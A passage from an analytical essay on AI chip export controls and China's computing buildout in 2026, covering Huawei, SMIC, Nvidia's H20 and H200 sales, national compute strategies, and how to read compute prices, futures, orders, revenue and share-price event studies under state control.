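The network is further along in monitoring computers than in sharing them. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that the monitoring platform covered about 72% of the country's AI computing capacity by the end of March 2026. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that the industry ministry announced in September that monitoring was nationwide. Moving work between data centres is harder because they use different makes of chip, and software written for Nvidia's chips often needs changes before it runs on Huawei's. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus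 data center compute power* concludes that machines with such different chips cannot form a single seamless cloud.

Connecting scattered data centres also does little to help a laboratory train a leading model, because the laboratory needs its chips in one place. CSIS expects Beijing to build single-site clusters so that at least one Chinese laboratory can nearly match the American ones.

The official figures for China's total capacity look plausible. Xinhua reports 2,185 exaflops (quintillion operations a second) for June 2026, up 177% in a year. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If the June figure uses 16-bit numbers, as the March one did, it equals about 2.2 million H100s. ChinaTalk's independent estimate for the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.8 million, excluding chips rented abroad. But the totals include Nvidia's chips, so rapid growth in capacity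 is not evidence that Chinese chipmakers are doing well.

### How the state supports Huawei and SMIC

The Chinese state influences the country's two most important AI chip companies in different ways. It owns part of SMIC, the foundry, through a national chip fund that it set up in 2014 and enlarged by 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024. Huawei says its employees own it, so officials influence it mainly through grants, research projects and orders.

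Customer orders may be the most important support that Chinese policy gives suppliers. Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau (2026), in *Industrial policy and technology linkages*, find that the policy gives favoured companies better access to inputs the state controls and introduces suppliers to buyers. Established industries become the first customers of new ones. In June 2026, for example, Huawei and the Hubei branch of China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, tested a system for running AI models on a live telecoms network. Such a trial gives Huawei a demanding user that will report faults, which a subsidy alone would not.

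Officials can also reserve part of the market for domestic chipmakers. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new data centres with state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips. In June 2026, Bloomberg's sources described a larger plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a connected network of AI data centres, with Huawei, China Mobile and China Telecom taking part (Nieuws.nl, *China bouwt landelijk netwerk van AI-datacenters*, 2026). Chinese technology would make up 80% of the network, according to Constantin's *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (2026).

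Finding enough chips is the obvious difficulty, as James (2026) notes in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to equal 880,000 H100s. If all of it went into the network, leaving none for other customers, and made up 80% of the computing power, the network could grow by only 1.1 million H100-equivalents a year. Companies will also want chips that earn back their cost, because the government expects them to pay for most of the country's computing and power networks (The Straits Times, *Six Networks*, 2026).

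### How Beijing turned down the H20

After Washington allowed Nvidia to resume sales of its H20 chip in July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip contained a hidden way to track it or switch it off. Nvidia denied that it did. Over the following weeks, officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, especially for government work, and Nvidia told some suppliers to stop production. The Financial Times reported that Howard Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology had offended senior leaders and hardened their position.

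The regulator published no proof of a hidden switch, but its worry was understandable. That May, members of Congress had proposed requiring exporters to fit chips with location checks, and a Chinese official could reasonably wonder what else a later law might require.

### The H200 and the chips in Hong Kong

The US and Chinese governments both had to agree before an H200 chip could reach a Chinese data centre. The United States approved exports in early 2026, and China then restricted purchases, as Feng (2026) recounts in *Game-changer?*. By May the United States had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

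In July Beijing relaxed its restrictions slightly, letting companies apply to buy limited numbers of Nvidia H200s, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), which put the likely total below 200,000. Companies had to state how many they wanted and why, and explain why a Chinese chip would not do. Officials wanted them to use the H200s for training and Chinese processors for running finished models, which weaker chips can handle more easily than training. Analysts told Feng that the aim was to relieve a shortage of computing power for training while Chinese chipmakers caught up.

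By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. The United States had cleared each company for up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted the rest kept outside the mainland (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). In November, two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026).

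The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $25,000 each, the chips would cost $15 billion. Nvidia shipped only $2.4 billion of its Hopper data-centre products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended in October, according to Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026). That would buy at most 96,000 H200s. Some of the stock may have arrived earlier, or Nvidia may not have counted it as sold, but the 600,000 figure needs better support than two anonymous sources.

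The companies evidently still wanted Nvidia's products. By late October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that US rules allow, with a total list price of over $35 billion, AsiaOne reports.

The American side then stopped the supply. On November 17 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping H200s to China, though it still held some export licences. Nvidia expected no data-centre computing revenue from China in the following quarter. Jensen Huang's return six days later did not restore Chinese buyers' confidence in American supply. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, quote a Singaporean economist who says China has learned not to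 depend on the goodwill of individual American executives.

### When it makes sense to refuse a better chip

A company that distrusts its supplier must weigh a saving now against the cost of being cut off later. Suppose a Chinese developer would save 30 million yuan by using H200s instead of Huawei's chips, but would have to spend 100 million yuan to rewrite its software and change suppliers if deliveries stopped. Buying the H200s is worthwhile if the developer thinks the chance of a cut-off is below 30%.

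The government may set a stricter limit, because an order for Huawei also helps other Chinese companies. Huawei learns from its customers, and programmers write software for its chips. If each order brings others a benefit of 20 million yuan, the country gains from the H200 purchase only if the chance of a cut-off is below 10%. In general, with S for the saving, L for the benefit to others of buying Chinese and C for the cost of a cut-off, the limit is

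(S − L) / C

If the risk is between 10% and 30%, the developer would want the H200s and the government would want to refuse them. Ding and Dafoe's test is meant to identify such cases for interference, and this one combines their cumulative and dependency externalities. Nvidia's sudden halt in November, about three months after the first large deliveries, suggests the risk was well above 10%.

But Beijing's caution also limited the computing power available in China. Fear of a cut-off can be a reason to stockpile, since an embargo does not disable chips already delivered. If there really were 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, importing them would have added more than a quarter to the computing power inside China. Keeping them out protected Huawei's market when Huawei could not meet demand. SMIC was running at 98% of capacity in November, and customers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year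 for the latest chips, an analyst told Kok and colleagues.

Encouraging companies to keep American chips abroad also left them more exposed to American rules. Data centres outside China supply roughly 30% of Chinese companies' AI computing power. Before November, the Institute for Progress expected this supply to grow from about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. The new US rule on remote access threatens most of this growth. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said less access could delay a future version of the company's AI model, and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its data centre plans.

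Chen Jing, a researcher quoted by Global Times, thinks Chinese companies can sustain current operations for another 6 to 12 months with the H20s and H200s they have, but will find it harder to assemble larger clusters to train the next generation of models.

### Does party direction make suppliers more effective?

Supporters of the Chinese system can cite its speed and persistence. Mathieu Duchâtel, in *China Trends 24*, calls China's chip policy a "relentless steamroller". China quickly built data centres where planners wanted them, and more than 80% of its AI capacity is now in eight national hubs. Huawei can invest in a new chip knowing that state-owned customers will probably buy it, whereas a Western newcomer has to persuade buyers to leave Nvidia. Ding holds two posts, which may also shorten the delay between finding a weak point in the supply chain and paying someone to fix it.

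The record in chipmaking is less impressive. China has funded its chipmakers for more than a decade, but Nvidia still had 55% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, according to an analyst cited by Kok and colleagues. State support has also produced expensive failures such as Wuhan Hongxin, a foundry project that local officials backed with plans for 128 billion yuan of investment. It collapsed without making chips commercially. And if officials tell customers to buy Huawei's products, Huawei and its sponsors can no longer rely on sales to show whether the products are good.

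Both sides have trouble separating the effects of party direction from those of circumstances. American export controls keep SMIC from buying the best lithography machines, so its slow progress does not prove that the party manages it badly. A protected market of that size might have helped Huawei under almost any government. The evidence suggests that party direction works better for building data centres, where the methods are known and the state controls land and much of the electricity supply, than for inventing the chips inside them.

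A fairer test would compare Chinese chip companies that received a lot of state help with similar ones that received little, and look at yields, defects and sales to customers who were free to buy elsewhere. Much of that information is secret, and CSIS expects China to conceal both its weaknesses and its strengths.

### Is Washington stretching national security?

Chinese officials and commentators say Washington uses security as an excuse to hold back a competitor. The Commerce Ministry said the November rule broke understandings between the two countries' leaders and endangered global chip supplies, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026). Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research institute, described to the party-run newspaper Global Times how the US applies its controls: "It eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses."

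American conduct gives this some support, since Washington has sold permission to export for a share of the revenue and treated controls as something to trade for rare earths. The November rule also applies to Chinese companies because of where they are headquartered, even if they have no known link to the army.

The objection goes too far if it denies any real security concern. A limit based on nationality is crude, but one based on declared purpose would be easy to evade, because a seller cannot reliably tell whether its chips will have civilian or military uses. Beijing also defines security broadly. Its industry ministry applies the word to all electronics manufacturing, and its regulator raised security doubts about the H20 without publishing evidence. The Chinese complaint is strongest on predictability. A government's warnings about dangerous chips would be more credible if it kept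 its security limits out of trade talks.

### Three ways to buy

Countries without a leading chipmaker face the same uncertainty with less bargaining power. Germany, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia have made different choices.

Germany hosts JUPITER, a supercomputer at the Jülich research centre that opened in September 2025. It has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 processors, each roughly equal to an H100 for AI. The machine and six years of operation cost about €500 million. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which European countries buy supercomputers together, owns the machine and paid half, and the German federal and state governments paid the rest. Renting as many H100s for one year at the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour would cost about $494 million, so public ownership looks much cheaper than renting if researchers keep the machine busy. But JUPITER has only about 0.1% of the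 AI computing power that the leading designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

The UAE sought computing power on a large scale. Its May 2025 deal with Washington for up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year included plans for a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts. At $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the chips would cost $25 billion a year. Reports at the time said that a fifth of the chips would go to G42, an Emirati company, and the rest to American companies operating there. The UAE also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as its own. Six months later the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, about a third of its reported yearly share. The number of chips that reach the UAE still depends on US licences.

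In Malaysia, private operators provide land, buildings and electricity for foreign customers, many of them Chinese. Kok and colleagues report that, after the November rule, bankers paused work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a data centre that would serve ByteDance. At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, the loan would buy about 9,600 chips. If they were B300s, that would be 48 times the number above which serving a Chinese company requires a licence. At least two companies that build Nvidia servers have also suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia.

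| | Germany (JUPITER) | UAE (Abu Dhabi campus) | Malaysia (ByteDance project) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | About 24,000 chips | Up to 500,000 chips a year for the country | About 9,600 chips, estimated from the loan |
| Cost | €500 million over six years | About $25 billion a year at full volume | $480 million loan for chips |
| Owner | European public body | Emirati and American companies | Private operator |
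| US permission | Mainly if it serves large Chinese customers | Export licences for the chips | Licences for the destination and for serving ByteDance |

Malaysia faces the most risk and has the least control. A change in American policy can remove its customers and its chips at the same time, and ByteDance can leave if Beijing asks it to. Malaysia does have some say over chip exports, since it has required companies since July 2025 to give 30 days' notice before re-exporting American AI chips. The UAE has more bargaining power because American companies want its money and electricity, but those companies will run much of the computing power there. Germany has the most control over who uses its machine, though it will need Nvidia or another foreign designer to replace the chips when they wear out.

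The German approach is the safest of the three for a government whose main aim is to support its own researchers. It would not suit a country that wants to train a leading commercial model, because training one takes far more chips than JUPITER has.

### Sharing computing power as a commons

In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) argues that there is a third option besides company and state control, in which users own or manage a resource together. The idea comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had looked after for centuries. The successful communities knew who could use the resource, linked what members took to what they contributed, let members help change the rules, and punished violations lightly at first and more severely if they continued.

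Computing power suits shared management in one respect. While one laboratory is using a chip, nobody else can, so laboratories that share chips need rules about turns. Suppose ten universities each buy 100 chips. Alone, none of them can run a job that needs 1,000. If they pool their chips, each can use all 1,000 for about 36 days a year. Each university gets the same total computing time as before, but it can train a model in five weeks that would have taken a year on its own machines.

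The arrangement could easily break down if members can use more computing power than they contribute. One university might leave its old chips in the pool and book everyone else's new ones, or all ten might want to use the pool in the weeks before a conference deadline. The members could count an hour on newer chips or in a busy week as more than one hour of use, and have someone they all trust check the records.

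Garrido-Merchán counts EuroHPC and the American National AI Research Resource as examples of pooled computing. Both widen access, but governments pay for them and largely set their rules, so they are more like public libraries than the fisheries Ostrom studied, where fishers made the rules themselves. China's national network pools far more chips and gives its users even less say. Governments could make EuroHPC more of a commons by letting researchers elect some of the people who allocate time on its JUPITER supercomputer.

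Shared ownership would protect the members from a cloud provider that raised its prices or preferred a bigger customer, and from a ministry that wanted the machines for its own projects. They would still depend on Washington and Nvidia to get the chips. The cost is modest for a small pool. At $25,000 each, 1,000 chips cost $25 million, not counting buildings and electricity, which is slightly less than Congress approved for the American research resource in a year.

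## How to read prices, orders and share prices under state control

In his 1945 essay against central planning, *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people. One knows of a half-empty ship, another of a machine that stands idle in the afternoons, and no planner could collect all of this in time to use it. Prices convey much of this knowledge instead. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises and people use less tin, even if they don't know the cause.

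Officials and investors who watch the price of computing power usually need to know why it rose, whereas Hayek stressed that tin users don't need to know why tin has become more expensive. The price of computing power might rise because chatbots have gained users, because companies are stocking up before a ban, or because a government has reserved capacity for itself. Only the growth in users is a good reason to build another factory.

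The argument also assumes that buyers and sellers can trade freely, that none of them is big enough to set the price, and that the price reflects any harm to outsiders. The market for AI chips meets none of these conditions. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) likens Nvidia's position to OPEC's in oil and concludes that the price of a high-end chip depends mostly on Nvidia's own decisions. Export controls also keep some buyers from bidding. The controls may be worth having for security, but they remove information from the price. An outsider can recover some of that information by comparing each figure with another that the policy affects differently.

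### What an hour on a chip costs

Cloud providers can change rental prices daily, so these prices respond to news faster than chip prices do. In a free market, rental prices depend on the cost of running a data centre and on what customers expect to earn from the computing. The US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), makes this point in *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), drawing on a July 2026 paper by the economist Federico Bandi. Bandi values a year's use of the world's installed AI chips at between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion, a wide range that suggests little is known about what customers really pay.

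Published prices for the same chip differ widely. In the week of October 12, 2026, the price of renting an H100 for an hour was $2.74 in an index of completed transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, or 29% more, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Both figures can be accurate, because providers advertise the rate they hope to get from walk-in customers, while large customers negotiate. The CFTC believes that private contracts with undisclosed prices account for most of the market's value.

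Changes over time are more informative, as long as they come from a single source. Ornn, which publishes compute price indices, recorded a rise in the H100's hourly price from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to September 7, 정 (2026) reports in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Ten days later, the cloud provider Nebius announced increases of 17% to 21% for its Nvidia chips from October 1, according to 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. When transaction prices and list prices rise together for both old and new chips, customers probably want more computing power than providers have. September's $3.28 and October's $2.74 come from different measures, so the gap between them doesn't show that prices fell sharply.

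Policy distorts rental prices mainly by dividing the market by country. If Chinese tenants have to leave data centres in Malaysia, rents there should fall, while rents in Virginia may not change. Ornn argues in *On Sovereign Compute* that the price of computing power increasingly depends on the country as well as the hardware. Ornn sells the indices that such a market would need and offers no regional prices as evidence, but the reasoning is sound. A world average would hide the effect of a rule that applies to only some countries.

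After price, the most useful figure is occupancy, the share of a provider's chips that customers are using. High prices and high occupancy indicate strong demand. If prices are high while many chips sit idle, somebody is hoarding them or a rule is keeping customers away.

### What futures could add

A rental price describes today's market, but a government considering a new chip factory needs to know about the market in three years. A futures contract fixes a price now for later settlement, so the price reflects what buyer and seller expect. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) describes contracts on the rental prices of Nvidia's H100 and B200. Each contract covers 730 hours, or one chip for a month. A developer that will need 73,000 hours in June could buy 100 contracts at $2.80 an hour. If the index is at $3.30 in June, the developer receives $36,500,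 which covers the increase in its rent.

These prices would be unusually good forecasts in one respect, because computing time can't be stored. A trader who expects oil to be expensive in June can buy it now and store it, which pulls today's price up towards the expected one. The June price of computing time can move a long way from today's, so the difference between two months' prices can isolate the expected effect of a policy. If the American rule on remote access came out and the March 2027 contract fell but the January one did not, traders would be expecting the rule's February deadline to free up chips.

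No such comparison was possible when the rule appeared. *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* (Campbell) reports that CME had planned to start trading on October 5, 2026, but would not have the CFTC's approval by then. CME's chief executive complained that Kalshi, a prediction market, already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). Another exchange, Nodal, has announced a competing contract. Ornn plans one on the exchange ICE, using an index that Ornn says is the first to rely only on completed trades (Markets Media, *Compute Becomes Currency of the AI Age*).

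The CFTC has reason to be careful, because some companies could move the price that determines their own payouts. A provider that held 10,000 contracts would be betting on the price of 7.3 million hours, so each 10-cent rise in the index would be worth $730,000 to it. If the index averaged 36 advertised rates, the provider could raise it by 10 cents by adding $3.60 to its own advertised rate, even if no customer paid that rate. An index of transactions is harder to manipulate, but a provider could still choose when and where to trade. CME Group (2026) discloses that the trading firm DRW backs Silicon Data, the company behind CME's index, so outsiders will want to know who sees the data first.

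Traders also need to agree on what they are trading. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes two rival units. The American unit is an hour of 16-bit arithmetic on an H100, with fixed conversion rates for other chips. A Chinese company, DataCanvas, bills by the "degree of compute", an hour at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Converting by arithmetic speed alone would make an hour on an H100 equal to just over three Chinese units, whatever the job. That conversion ignores memory speed, as does the American unit.

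Ornn expects such problems to pass, because government interference in oil and natural gas eventually led to public benchmarks and futures. Its third example, rare earths, is less encouraging, because China's 2010 restrictions led other countries to build stockpiles and open mines, but Ornn mentions no futures market that followed.

### How an export ban splits one price into two

An export limit lowers the price at home and raises it abroad. Suppose Nvidia has 100,000 chips to sell. With free trade, American buyers buy 80,000 and Chinese buyers buy 20,000, all at $30,000 each. In either country, the price has to fall by $500 to sell each additional 1,000 chips. The US government then limits exports to 5,000 chips.

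| | Chips sold at home | Home price | Chips sold abroad | Foreign price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free trade | 80,000 | $30,000 | 20,000 | $30,000 |
| Export limit | 95,000 | $22,500 | 5,000 | $37,500 |

Permission to export one more chip is worth the $15,000 price gap. For 5,000 chips that is $75 million, which goes to Nvidia if it holds the licences, to the government if it charges the full gap for the licences, or to a middleman who buys at home and resells abroad. Nvidia's total revenue falls from $3 billion to about $2.3 billion, mostly because of the lower price at home.

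In practice, Nvidia can make fewer chips, or more of another model, which would bring the US price back up. During a shortage, it may also have been charging less than the most eager buyers would pay, to keep regular customers. The limit would then shorten the queue in the United States without changing the price. Waiting times are therefore a useful second figure when a seller holds its prices steady.

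In late October 2026, sellers in mainland China wanted more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s. That is over $100,000 per chip at seven yuan to the dollar, compared with about $25,000 for the chip alone from Nvidia. The other parts of the server account for some of the gap, and the 25% American duty for about $6,000. Most of the rest is the value of government permission, which both Washington and Beijing could give or withhold. If 600,000 licensed H200s really were waiting in Hong Kong, American licences were no longer scarce and most of the premium came from Beijing's limits on imports. The price of an H200 in Hong Kong would settle this, because a price close to Nvidia's would mean that nearly all of the gap arose at the mainland border.

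The black-market premium on chips that Washington does not license at all, such as the B300, also has to cover the smuggler's costs and risk. The premium alone is a poor measure of enforcement, because it could fall if smugglers found an easier route or if Chinese companies lost interest because Huawei's chips had improved. To tell which had happened, an official would have to check whether the quantity smuggled had gone up or down.

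### Orders and the rush to beat a rule

Customers place orders months or years before delivery, based on what they expect to need. In a free market, orders are therefore a better guide to future demand than current sales. Under export controls, orders also reflect what customers expect officials to do.

A company that fears a ban will order early, so the orders placed after a deadline are the best check on those placed before it. Suppose a company normally buys 10,000 chips a quarter, and a rule is due at the end of June. It orders 18,000 in the second quarter, 2,000 in the third and 10,000 in the fourth. An analyst who looked at only one quarter could mistake the second for an 80% jump in demand or the third for a collapse. The average over the three quarters is 10,000, so demand never changed. If orders had instead settled at 6,000 a quarter after the rule, the drop in demand would be real.

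Something like this probably happened with the H20. In April 2025 The Information reported that Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion of the chips in the first three months of the year. One reason to hurry was fear of a ban, and another was the success of DeepSeek's models that winter, which made many companies want to run them. The ban came before most of the orders could be filled, so there were no later quarters of orders that might have shown how much each reason mattered.

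Buyers can also order a product that none of them would choose freely. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered millions of Nvidia's weaker graphics cards in 2026. Those orders show strong demand for computing power that the companies could legally buy, but little about how much they valued that card.

Orders cancelled after the November rule are just as hard to interpret. The $12.58 billion of cloud business that SemiAnalysis counts combines delayed deals with cancelled ones. AIAIAI.FYI, citing the same source, adds that Nvidia told partners to halt server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries and that Chinese laboratories may move training home and run finished models overseas. A delayed order may still go ahead once lawyers have reviewed the rule. If an American company takes the chips instead, the Malaysian operator loses the business but Nvidia still sells the chips.

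Announced investment is weaker evidence than an order, because a company may announce a plan to please a government. When the commerce secretary promises to exempt companies that produce in the United States from a tariff, those companies have a reason to announce the largest plan they can defend. In 2017 Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer also known as Hon Hai, promised to invest $10 billion in Wisconsin and create 13,000 jobs in return for large state subsidies. By 2021 a revised agreement had reduced this to $672 million and 1,454 jobs. Stronger evidence includes money already spent, machines already installed, and purchase commitments in the company's accounts that it would have to pay to cancel.

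### Where Nvidia's revenue really comes from

Auditors check revenue, so it is more reliable than an announcement, but its breakdown by country is easy to misread. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia recorded $23.7 billion, or 18% of its revenue, from customers billed in Singapore. Citing the company's filing, Caro (2026) points out in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* that shipments to Singapore came to less than 2% of revenue. Since total revenue was about $130 billion, at least $21 billion of the goods billed there must have gone elsewhere.

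Nvidia said that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoices, which is common in international business. The gap shows that the billing figures were useless for locating the chips, but it does not by itself show that any were smuggled.

The company now counts revenue by where its customers have their headquarters, which leaves a different gap in the figures. If an American cloud company pays for chips through its Singapore office, installs them in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese developer, the sale counts as American revenue, and the figures don't show where the chips are or who uses them.

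| Way of counting | Country that gets the sale |
|---|---|
| Address on the invoice | Singapore |
| Place of delivery | Malaysia |
| Headquarters of the buyer | United States |
| Headquarters of the user | China |

American policy on remote access depends on the last row, which does not appear in Nvidia's accounts. Caro notes that Nvidia acknowledges in its latest annual report that "the end customer and shipping location may be different". More than two-thirds of the company's revenue now comes from customers headquartered in the United States, but this does not mean that two-thirds of the chips are there or serve Americans.

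Changing the method also makes comparisons across years unreliable. If Nvidia moves $10 billion of American companies' purchases from the Singapore line to the United States line, its reported sales fall in Singapore and rise in the United States, even though the chips have not moved. Customs records are the best check on Nvidia's figures, because officials compile them from shipments. They also have gaps, as the mismatch between Chinese and Taiwanese server statistics showed, but for different reasons.

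### What the H20 write-down measured

The H20 licence requirement of April 2025 left the clearest trace of policy in Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion, but recorded $4.5 billion after finding other uses for some of the materials. The charge covered finished chips, parts, and promises to buy more from suppliers. Excluding some accounting items, Nvidia's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods) was 61% that quarter, and would have been 71.3% without the charge.

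People often quote the write-down as the cost of the ban, but Nvidia gave three figures that measure different things:

- It lost $4.5 billion on goods and commitments that it could no longer use.
- It was unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s before the quarter ended.
- It expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter.

Adding these figures together would count some chips twice, once at what they cost to make and again at the price a customer would have paid. The write-down is also a poor measure of demand, because a company has to make the same entry whether the law forbids a chip's sale or nobody wants the chip. The H20's sales just before the ban came to $4.6 billion in less than a full quarter, so customers clearly wanted it.

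The charge was large because Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, and few companies elsewhere wanted it. But in the next quarter Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China and reversed $180 million of the charge. A write-down caused by policy is more likely to shrink later than one caused by obsolescence, because the policy may change or another buyer may appear.

### A record quarter without much of China

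On November 17, 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Hopper data-centre products shipped to China brought in $2.4 billion, about 2% of the total. Without those sales, revenue would still have nearly doubled. Nvidia grew very fast elsewhere despite any Chinese sales it lost to the controls.

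The revenue figure probably understates demand, because revenue in a shortage mostly measures supply. Rising rental prices for the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, are better evidence that customers were still short of chips.

There are also reasons to discount it slightly. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) notes that Nvidia has invested in many of the companies that buy its chips. If Nvidia puts $1 billion into a cloud start-up that spends it on Nvidia's products, the sale is real but the demand came partly from Nvidia. Some foreign orders come from governments that want their own AI capacity whether or not it is profitable. The customers' revenue from their own users would show how much of the spending can continue once investors and ministries are no longer willing to fund it.

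### How to run an event study

Revenue covers the past quarter, while a share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn over many years, so it can change within minutes of a new rule. But share prices also move with the whole market, so economists use an event study to estimate how much of a move is specific to the company.

Suppose a chip supplier's shares fall 6% on the day of a new export rule, while the market falls 1%. The economist first looks at an earlier, ordinary period, perhaps 200 trading days, and finds that the supplier's shares typically move 1.5% for every 1% move in the market. On a day when the market fell 1%, they would have been expected to fall 1.5% anyway. The remainder is the abnormal return:

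−6% − (1.5 × −1%) = −4.5%

The economist then checks whether −4.5% is unusual. If the shares' abnormal return is often 4% or 5% in either direction, the result could easily be chance. If it normally stays within 1%, something moved the shares, but it may not have been the rule, so the economist also has to search for other news from the same day.

The method measures only surprise. If investors already thought the rule had a 70% chance of passing, they had priced in 70% of the damage, so the 4.5% fall reflects only the remaining 30% and the full effect would be 15%. A small reaction to a big rule may mean that the rule was harmless or that investors expected it. Measuring over a longer period captures the effect of earlier leaks, but also that of more unrelated news.

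In the case of the H20 ban, Nvidia disclosed the licence requirement after trading closed on April 15, 2025. The next day its shares fell 6.9% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 2.2%. With the same sensitivity of 1.5, the abnormal return was about −3.6%. Nvidia was worth roughly $2.7 trillion, so the abnormal loss was nearly $100 billion, or about 18 times the $5.5 billion charge it had announced. Investors seem to have been considering years of lost Chinese sales, or what Washington might ban next. Other bad news may also have caused some of the fall, since tariff announcements were unsettling investors that month.

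### What American suppliers lost

One company's bad day is weak evidence, and researchers learn more by averaging over many such cases. Matteo Crosignani, Lina Han, Marco Macchiavelli and André Silva did this in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report. They used supply-chain data to identify American suppliers of Chinese companies that the US government had placed under export controls, then compared those suppliers with similar American companies that had no such customers.

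The suppliers' shares had an average abnormal return of about −2.5% around the announcements, a loss of about $857 million per supplier and $130 billion in total. As far as one can tell from the later accounts, the fall was justified, because the suppliers went on to earn lower profits, borrow less from banks and employ fewer people.

The study also found that affected suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones that the controls did not cover. Caution or fear of future restrictions may explain this. A control can therefore reduce trade well beyond the transactions it restricts. The researchers found no sign that suppliers replaced the lost customers with new ones in the United States or in friendly countries.

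That last finding may not apply to Nvidia in 2026. Most companies in the study sold into ordinary markets, where losing a customer means losing a sale. A company with more orders than it can fill can sell the chips to another customer, unless it designed them only for China, as with the H20. The study also measures shareholders' losses but not the country's security gains, so it cannot show whether the controls were worthwhile. A $130 billion loss would be justified if it prevented a serious military threat, but not if Chinese customers simply bought the same parts in Japan.

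### Why November 2026 is so hard to read

An event study needs one piece of news at a time. In November 2026 Nvidia's shareholders got at least five in two weeks.

| Date | News | Nvidia's shares |
|---|---|---|
| November 12 | Jensen Huang resigns | Close 4.3% lower, at $166.19 |
| November 16 | The rule on remote access comes out | |
| November 17 | Record results; H200 shipments to China have stopped | |
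| About November 18 | The board declines Huang's offer to return | |
| November 19 | The rule takes effect | |
| November 20 | Last trading day before Huang's return | Close at about $125 |
| November 23 | The board reinstates Huang | Open about 33% higher, at $165.57 |

The measured effect of Jensen Huang's resignation on Nvidia's share price depends heavily on the hours chosen. ABC News' *Nvidia stock tumbles after CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026) covered the drop on the morning of the announcement. AiSeek's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns; shares briefly fall more than 14%* (2026) reports that the shares fell about 8% in late trading the night before, when the first reports appeared. They were down more than 14% at one point the next day but recovered most of that by the close. An analyst could honestly report an effect of 4%, 8% or 14%. The shares had also lost about a quarter of their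 value since their October record of $239.24, and some of that may have come from investors who had heard rumours.

The larger fall came later, when the shares lost about another 25% between the close on November 12 and the close on November 20. The new rule came out in the middle of this period, but it may not explain the whole fall. Nvidia also announced that its H200 business in China had stopped, and the board refused to take Huang back while Congress was investigating the company. The record results should have pushed the share price up.

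Many summaries date the rule to November 19, when it took effect, so an event study that relies on them would miss the announcement. Haslam (2026) reported the rule in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* on November 16 at 4:50 p.m. New York time, after the stock market had closed. Investors could first trade on that report in regular hours on November 17, the day of Nvidia's results. Some of the rule's effect may have started earlier. Downing reported on November 9 that Nvidia was already requiring its overseas cloud partners to keep 51% of their business non-Chinese.

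When Huang returned, the shares opened within 1% of their price on the day he left. Good results may have offset the damage from the rule, so the similar price doesn't show that the rule cost Nvidia nothing. The jump of about $41 a share, across some 24 billion shares, added nearly $1 trillion to Nvidia's value, which is a lot for one executive. Huamani and Madhani report that President Trump had called for the reinstatement and said his administration had told Nvidia it had no security concerns about Huang. Investors may have been paying for the president's goodwill and a lower risk of penalties as well as for Huang, so the jump doesn't measure what he is worth as a manager.

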